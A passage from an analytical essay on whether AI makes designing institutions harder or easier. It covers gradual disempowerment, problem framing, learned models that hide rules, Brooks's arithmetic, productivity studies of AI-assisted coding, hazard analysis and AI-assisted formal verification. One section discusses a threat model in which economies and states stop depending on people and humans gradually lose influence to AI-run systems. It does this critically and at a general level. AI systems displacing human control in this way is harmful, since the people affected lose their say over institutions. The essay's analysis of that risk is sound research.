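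A fair test would compare similar courts or hospitals over several years, some with AI and some without. Researchers could count how often each revised its rules and how many appeals against its decisions succeeded, and check whether junior staff could take over from senior ones. If the organisations with AI did as well as the others, Hartzog and Silbey would be wrong. Falling public trust alone would not prove them right, because trust was already falling.

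### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

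Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the US economy, and pay for work has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Governments can depend on people in a similar way. Suppose a government raises £90 of every £100 of its revenue by taxing its citizens' wages and spending. It loses most of its income if they strike, emigrate or become too ill to work, so it has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals whoever is in office. If it instead raises the £90 from companies whose AI systems do the work, that reason largely disappears, even though citizens can still vote.

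Kulveit and colleagues think AI could bring this about because it may eventually do nearly all cognitive work. Weaving machines and calculators took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to other work. If AI can do that work too, there may be no other work for people to move to.

People could lose influence over the economy without any AI system seizing power. A company that has people check every decision loses business to one that does not. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers depend on AI even more. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many can no longer afford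 necessities.

This is harder for designers to fix than a badly chosen tool. Every hospital and tax office could make a sensible decision about its own software and still contribute to the problem, and none of them can solve it by improving only its own arrangements.

The argument that AI could make the economy less dependent on people is mostly theoretical. Its figures show how large that dependence is, but not that it is shrinking. Labour's share of income held steady as electricity and computers spread, but those technologies left people other work to do, so this doesn't show what would happen if a machine left them none.

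Some governments already get their revenue largely from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists have long debated whether oil revenue makes rulers less answerable to the public. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can continue to serve people after the government becomes less dependent on their money. But even oil states need people as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about states that might not need people for those jobs either.

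In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and leave out organised resistance. He finds that *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička expects people to form movements and fight over AI, and thinks their response will depend on what they believe about it. Expectations about AI could change what happens, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. The future might therefore branch or reverse rather than follow the steady slide that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts.

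The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that economic, cultural and political pressures would weaken the resistance. The two papers disagree about whether the resistance or these pressures would be stronger, and neither measures this. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, since he expects the conflict itself to be a major disruption, perhaps before very advanced AI exists.

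Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about the economy if AI came to do most cognitive work and labour's share of the economy stayed near 60 per cent. If that share fell sharply but governments still paid for schools and still lost elections, they would be wrong that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. They think people's loss of influence could be irreversible, so waiting for decisive evidence might mean waiting too long. Statisticians can already track how much of a state's revenue comes from its citizens' work.

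### When a provisional answer becomes permanent

A designer has to decide what the problem is before she can solve it. Gerhard Fischer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, calls this "problem framing" in *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age* (2026), and thinks AI makes it harder to revisit. He argues that AI turns provisional descriptions of a problem into infrastructure that people then build on, and that it hides the breakdowns that used to make them think again.

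His main example involves no AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that could be locked from inside. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as its designers intended, but they had described the problem as keeping intruders out, which did not cover a pilot who was himself the danger.

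AI could make it harder for an institution to notice that its categories are wrong. Suppose clerks in a housing office sort tenants' complaints into twelve categories, and a new insulation material starts causing mould. The mould complaints don't fit any category, so they pile up on someone's desk, and the manager can see from the pile that the categories are wrong. A model that must choose one of the twelve will spread these complaints across heating, repairs and cleaning. No pile forms, and the monthly report may even show faster sorting.

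Fischer offers little direct evidence that this is happening. He cites a 2025 experiment by Joongi Shin and colleagues that found no evidence that language models help people reframe problems. Experienced designers got some new ideas from the models, while inexperienced ones did not benefit. This result is a reason not to rely on AI to notice when a problem is badly described, but it does not show that AI makes bad descriptions more permanent.

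His account may also overstate how reliably visible breakdowns led to redesign in the past. In November 2013, sixteen months before the Germanwings crash, the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. Germanwings still allowed a pilot to be alone in the cockpit, although American airlines already had another crew member step in when one pilot left. The Post Office likewise went on trusting Horizon despite years of complaints.

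Fischer himself raises two of the best objections to his claim. The first is that hindsight makes it easy to tell a persuasive story about how a different description would have prevented a disaster. The second is that the opacity of language models may be a problem designers can solve. His claim would also look doubtful if offices revised their categories as often after adopting AI as they did before. The housing office could make such revision more likely by letting the model answer "none of these" and by having a person read a random sample of complaints in full.

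### Rules that nobody wrote

If earlier tools also remade institutions, AI presents a new kind of difficulty only if it differs from them in some other way. The Dutch travel expenses case suggests one such difference. The system's designers had turned the statute into explicit rules, so a judge could compare their interpretation with the law and reject it.

Now suppose the grants office had trained a model on its old decisions. The model might have learned to give women less, without containing any rule about sewing. Hartzog and Silbey observe that AI may move judgement to the people who design the system rather than replace it, as Bovens and Zouridis found with ordinary software. With a learned model, though, the designers may never have made the judgement either. A court could still discover the pattern by comparing men's and women's grants. But an individual student who appealed would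 have no written rule to challenge, and the office might not know what to change if she won.

The AI's designers may also work for another organization. A minister can tell an agency to correct its decision tree, but cannot order a foreign company to retrain a model that thousands of other customers use. Fischer therefore proposes that anyone who builds a language model into such a system should provide transparency about the model, notice of which version is running, a choice of models and oversight by the community that depends on it. Contracts can secure some of these conditions, but they can't make an opaque model understandable. Fischer also doubts that developers will ever let users fully modify the models.

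An agency can also preserve its ability to notice mistakes. It could send one case in twenty, chosen at random, to officials who decide it without seeing the model's answer. Comparing their decisions with the model's would show where the model departs from the officials' reading of the law. The officials would also stay in practice and keep arguing about what the rules should mean. The agency would save less on salaries, and it would have to start while it still has people who know how to decide cases.

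## Can AI make the designing easier?

An agency that has officials decide some of its cases could still use AI to draft rules, write software and look for hazards. If AI did this work well enough, design could become easier overall, even though learned components add their own difficulties.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so it would be the last invention people ever needed to make. In his essay, Norvig says he thinks this idea treats intelligence as a single superpower. He once spent an hour reading news about the Middle East and thinking, without finding a solution. He is fairly sure that a machine as clever as a person but a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

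In that hour, the machine would do about six weeks of thinking. Diplomats have spent far longer on the Middle East, so Norvig is probably right that the conflict doesn't continue because people have thought too little about it. But he imagines a machine that thinks alone. A machine that helped negotiators find a deal both sides preferred to fighting would be useful even if it couldn't make them sign it.

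### What intractability rules out

Norvig also appeals to computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem requires. Some problems require so much that cleverness doesn't help.

For example, a hospital planning a 28-day rota for 30 nurses, with four options per nurse each day (early, late, night or off), has 4⁸⁴⁰ possible rotas, a number with more than 500 digits. No computer can try them all. A clever method would skip most of them, but scheduling problems like this are typically NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

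If the time needed grows with the square of the number of items, n, then designing with 100 items takes four times as long as with 50. If it grows as 2ⁿ, it takes 2⁵⁰ times as long, or about a quadrillion times.

However, these results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that always finds the best answer, but many real cases are easier, and an answer close to the best is often good enough. A hospital, for example, can manage with a rota slightly worse than the best one. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points in a chip-making problem and proved that no tour was shorter. When distances behave like those on a map, a fast method from 1976 always produces a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Some other problems are hard even to approximate.

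Human designers also face intractable problems, but they have still built hospitals. Intractability is a better argument against Good's all-purpose designer than against AI as an assistant. Disagreement about goals is a more serious obstacle. No search can find the best rota if the nurses disagree about whether fairness means equal numbers of night shifts or fewer nights for parents of small children.

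### Deciding what to build

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) distinguished the essential difficulty of software, which is working out exactly what a program must do, from the accidental difficulty of expressing this in a programming language and getting it to run on a machine. Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

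He supported this with some arithmetic. Suppose a fraction a of the work is accidental, and a new tool makes that part k times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Even a tool that did the accidental part instantly would make the job ten times faster only if that part had been nine tenths of the work. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, so the gain would be less than a factor of two. He did not expect a breakthrough from the AI of his day, including programs built on rules taken from human experts. Today O'Reilly's *The Mythical Agent Month* describes coding agents as probably the most powerful tool yet against accidental difficulty. Brooks could accept that and still maintain that most of the work is conceptual.

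Suppose a hospital wants a triage system, which decides how urgently each emergency patient needs a doctor.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What people still have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Summarising complaints and drafting options | Whether fewer deaths, shorter waits or equal treatment comes first |
| Choosing the cut-off for "urgent" | Calculating what each cut-off would have done to past patients | How many longer waits are acceptable to catch one more emergency |
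| Writing the software | Most of the code and its tests | Little, once they have settled the earlier questions |
| Connecting it to patient records | Converting data between formats | Who may see which records |
| Testing it | Inventing unusual patients | What the right decision is for each of them |
| Putting it to use | Writing training material | Who may overrule the system, and who answers for a death in the waiting room |

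If the project takes 50 weeks and 20 of those weeks are spent on the work in the middle column, AI that does this work ten times faster would cut the project to 32 weeks. Even if AI did the work instantly, the project would still take 30 weeks.

Choosing the cut-off shows why the remaining weeks are hard to shorten. Suppose one cut-off would have caught 190 of last year's 200 heart attacks. A lower one would have caught 198, but it would also have moved 2,500 patients with minor complaints up the queue. A computer can produce these figures in minutes, but doctors, managers and patients still have to choose between the two cut-offs.

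AI can also help with the essential part by making it faster to build rough prototypes. Brooks recommended building them quickly because he thought that clients don't know what they want and can't specify a modern system correctly until they have tried some versions of it. A hospital that can get three working versions of its triage screen in a week can show them to nurses and discover early that two departments mean different things by "urgent".

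The programmer Dan Luu rejects Brooks's arithmetic. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, he argues that nobody can put a limit on the accidental share of the work, because people never attempt tasks that their tools make too laborious. His example is analysing a huge store of performance data at his job, which nobody would have considered in 1986 because computers were too small and slow. The same may be true of institutions. Hospital staff who have never been able to test a proposed rule on ten years of patient records won't think of that as one of the difficulties of design. Luu is persuasive about programming, but faster tools do not settle which patients should wait longest.

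### Twice the code, a few more releases

The best recent evidence on AI as a design aid comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting.

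The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and some other statistical methods gave smaller effects. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and He and colleagues regard their result more as an upper bound than as an industry average.

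Human review did not keep pace with the growth in code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Developers did not have to reverse changes more often, which is mildly reassuring, but a subtle defect can go unnoticed for longer than the study lasted.

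AI raised output by about 44 per cent in codebases created since 2022. In older codebases the increase was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. Hospitals and tax offices often depend on old software, so they may gain less than the company studied did.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) investigated how much of the extra code written with AI reached users. They used GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers, matching each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With the full set of tools, including agents that work on their own, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 per cent more commits (bundles of related changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. In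 four app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at later stages, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. A value of zero would mean that each piece of code needs a fixed amount of human work, and a high value would mean that extra code could easily replace human work. At 0.25, even unlimited code would increase the number of releases only up to a limit without more human work.

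Neither study measured how long people spent deciding what to build, so the results may not confirm Brooks, even though they appear to. Both describe a bottleneck that is largely in checking and publishing code, which better tools may relieve. Demirer and colleagues also left out software that organisations build for internal use, which is the kind a hospital or an agency would most often design.

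### Who looks for hazards first?

Safety engineers can save time by letting AI draft a list of hazards. Siddique argues in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that this can make the final list worse. An engineer who starts from a draft tends to think in its categories. She spends most of her time checking its entries rather than looking for missing ones, and she may doubt a hazard she finds if it isn't in the draft. Her managers may also give her less time because the draft took only minutes. A draft for a care robot might cover mechanical failures and collisions but leave out how a person with dementia could react to the robot.

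Siddique turns this theory into a formula for the share of hazards found. He assumes that an engineer alone finds 85 per cent and the AI 65 per cent. When she reviews the AI's draft, her chance of finding each hazard it missed is 0.85 multiplied by a reduction for each of the four effects:

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.68

On these assumptions, the engineer and the AI together find fewer hazards than she would have found alone.

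| Way of working | Share of hazards found in Siddique's model |
|---|---|
| An engineer works alone | 85% |
| AI drafts the list and the engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| AI does only the formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| The engineer makes her own list, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique based all these percentages on values he considered plausible, not on measurements, and the ranking partly follows from how he built the formulas. For instance, when the engineer works first, his formula starts with her 85 per cent and can only raise it. The 88 per cent comes almost entirely from having three engineers, since removing the AI from that formula lowers the result by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

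The experiments he cites support only parts of the theory. Experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4, an older model, proposed for STPA analyses. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI worsened performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond its abilities, but the consultants were not looking for hazards. Neither result shows that a draft narrows what safety engineers look for. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of engineers the draft before they start and the other half the same draft after they have made their own lists. Until then, having engineers write their own list first is a sensible precaution.

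### When checking becomes cheap

The case that AI makes design easier is much stronger for work that a machine can check. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that a program meets it in every case. A small program called a proof checker inspects each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this suits AI, because the checker rejects any step the AI made up. Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. By 2009, researchers had spent 20 person-years proving 8,700 lines of code correct in seL4, the core of an operating system.

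Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with a core of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it because a program checks it. No method can decide for every possible program whether it meets its specification. That limit, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s, is another worst-case result and did not prevent a proof about xv6.

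*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, estimates that the cost of such assurance fell roughly 20- to 40-fold. The estimate is a self-assessment. AI also makes large conversions of existing code more practical. Airbnb's engineers reported in 2025 that language models had helped them convert nearly 3,500 test files in six weeks, which they had expected to take a year and a half by hand. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof into another proof language.

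People still had to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the overall argument and helped design its intermediate steps, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Their main theorem limits what may appear on the screen. If someone types a command to print "hello world", the system may print only those words or certain error messages. A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran xv6 to check that it does produce output. The theorem also does not cover whether one program can spy on another.

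Kleppmann expects the main challenge to move from writing proofs to writing the right specification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly argues that AI has made it easier to produce candidate proofs and designs, but has not by itself made it easier to know whether to trust them.

The Robodebt scheme shows why the specification matters. Even if engineers had proved that its software averaged income without error, the debts would have been just as false. A specification based on the statute would have exposed the mismatch between the software and the law.

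Designers can also choose where to use AI. For a task that people can specify, such as calculating a benefit, an agency could have AI write conventional software and prove it correct, which would keep learned components out of the system. This would not work for tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a pedestrian.

### Trying out rules before adopting them

Institutions can also test a rule by simulating it. Finance ministries have long simulated proposed tax changes using data from sample households. AI could make this practical for a hospital or a town council by writing the simulation and inventing unusual cases. A simulation would have exposed Robodebt's false debts before the scheme began, although the government's own lawyers had already given the government reason to stop.

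Simulations are also less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to a rule. Raphael Koster and colleagues at the Google-owned AI company DeepMind tried to address this problem in a 2022 experiment. Groups of four people played an investment game in which they started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund. The researchers trained simulated players to imitate the human players, and an AI system used the simulated players to search for a way of sharing the proceeds that people would vote for. New groups of people then tried the AI's rule and several standard alternatives, and a majority preferred the AI's.

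Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested whether AI could help people agree. In their 2024 study, small groups in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on divisive political questions. An AI system drafted statements that a whole group might endorse, then revised them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators somewhat more than half the time, and the groups became less divided.

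Better drafting may therefore ease some conflicts a little, a possibility that Norvig's example of the Middle East leaves out. But Tessler's participants did not have to give up land, money or a place in a queue. Koster's players had only small amounts of money at stake, and the researchers had already decided that the best rule was the one that won the most votes. A hospital that chose its triage rule this way would first have to decide whose votes to count, and whether healthy people should have as much say as the patients in the waiting room.
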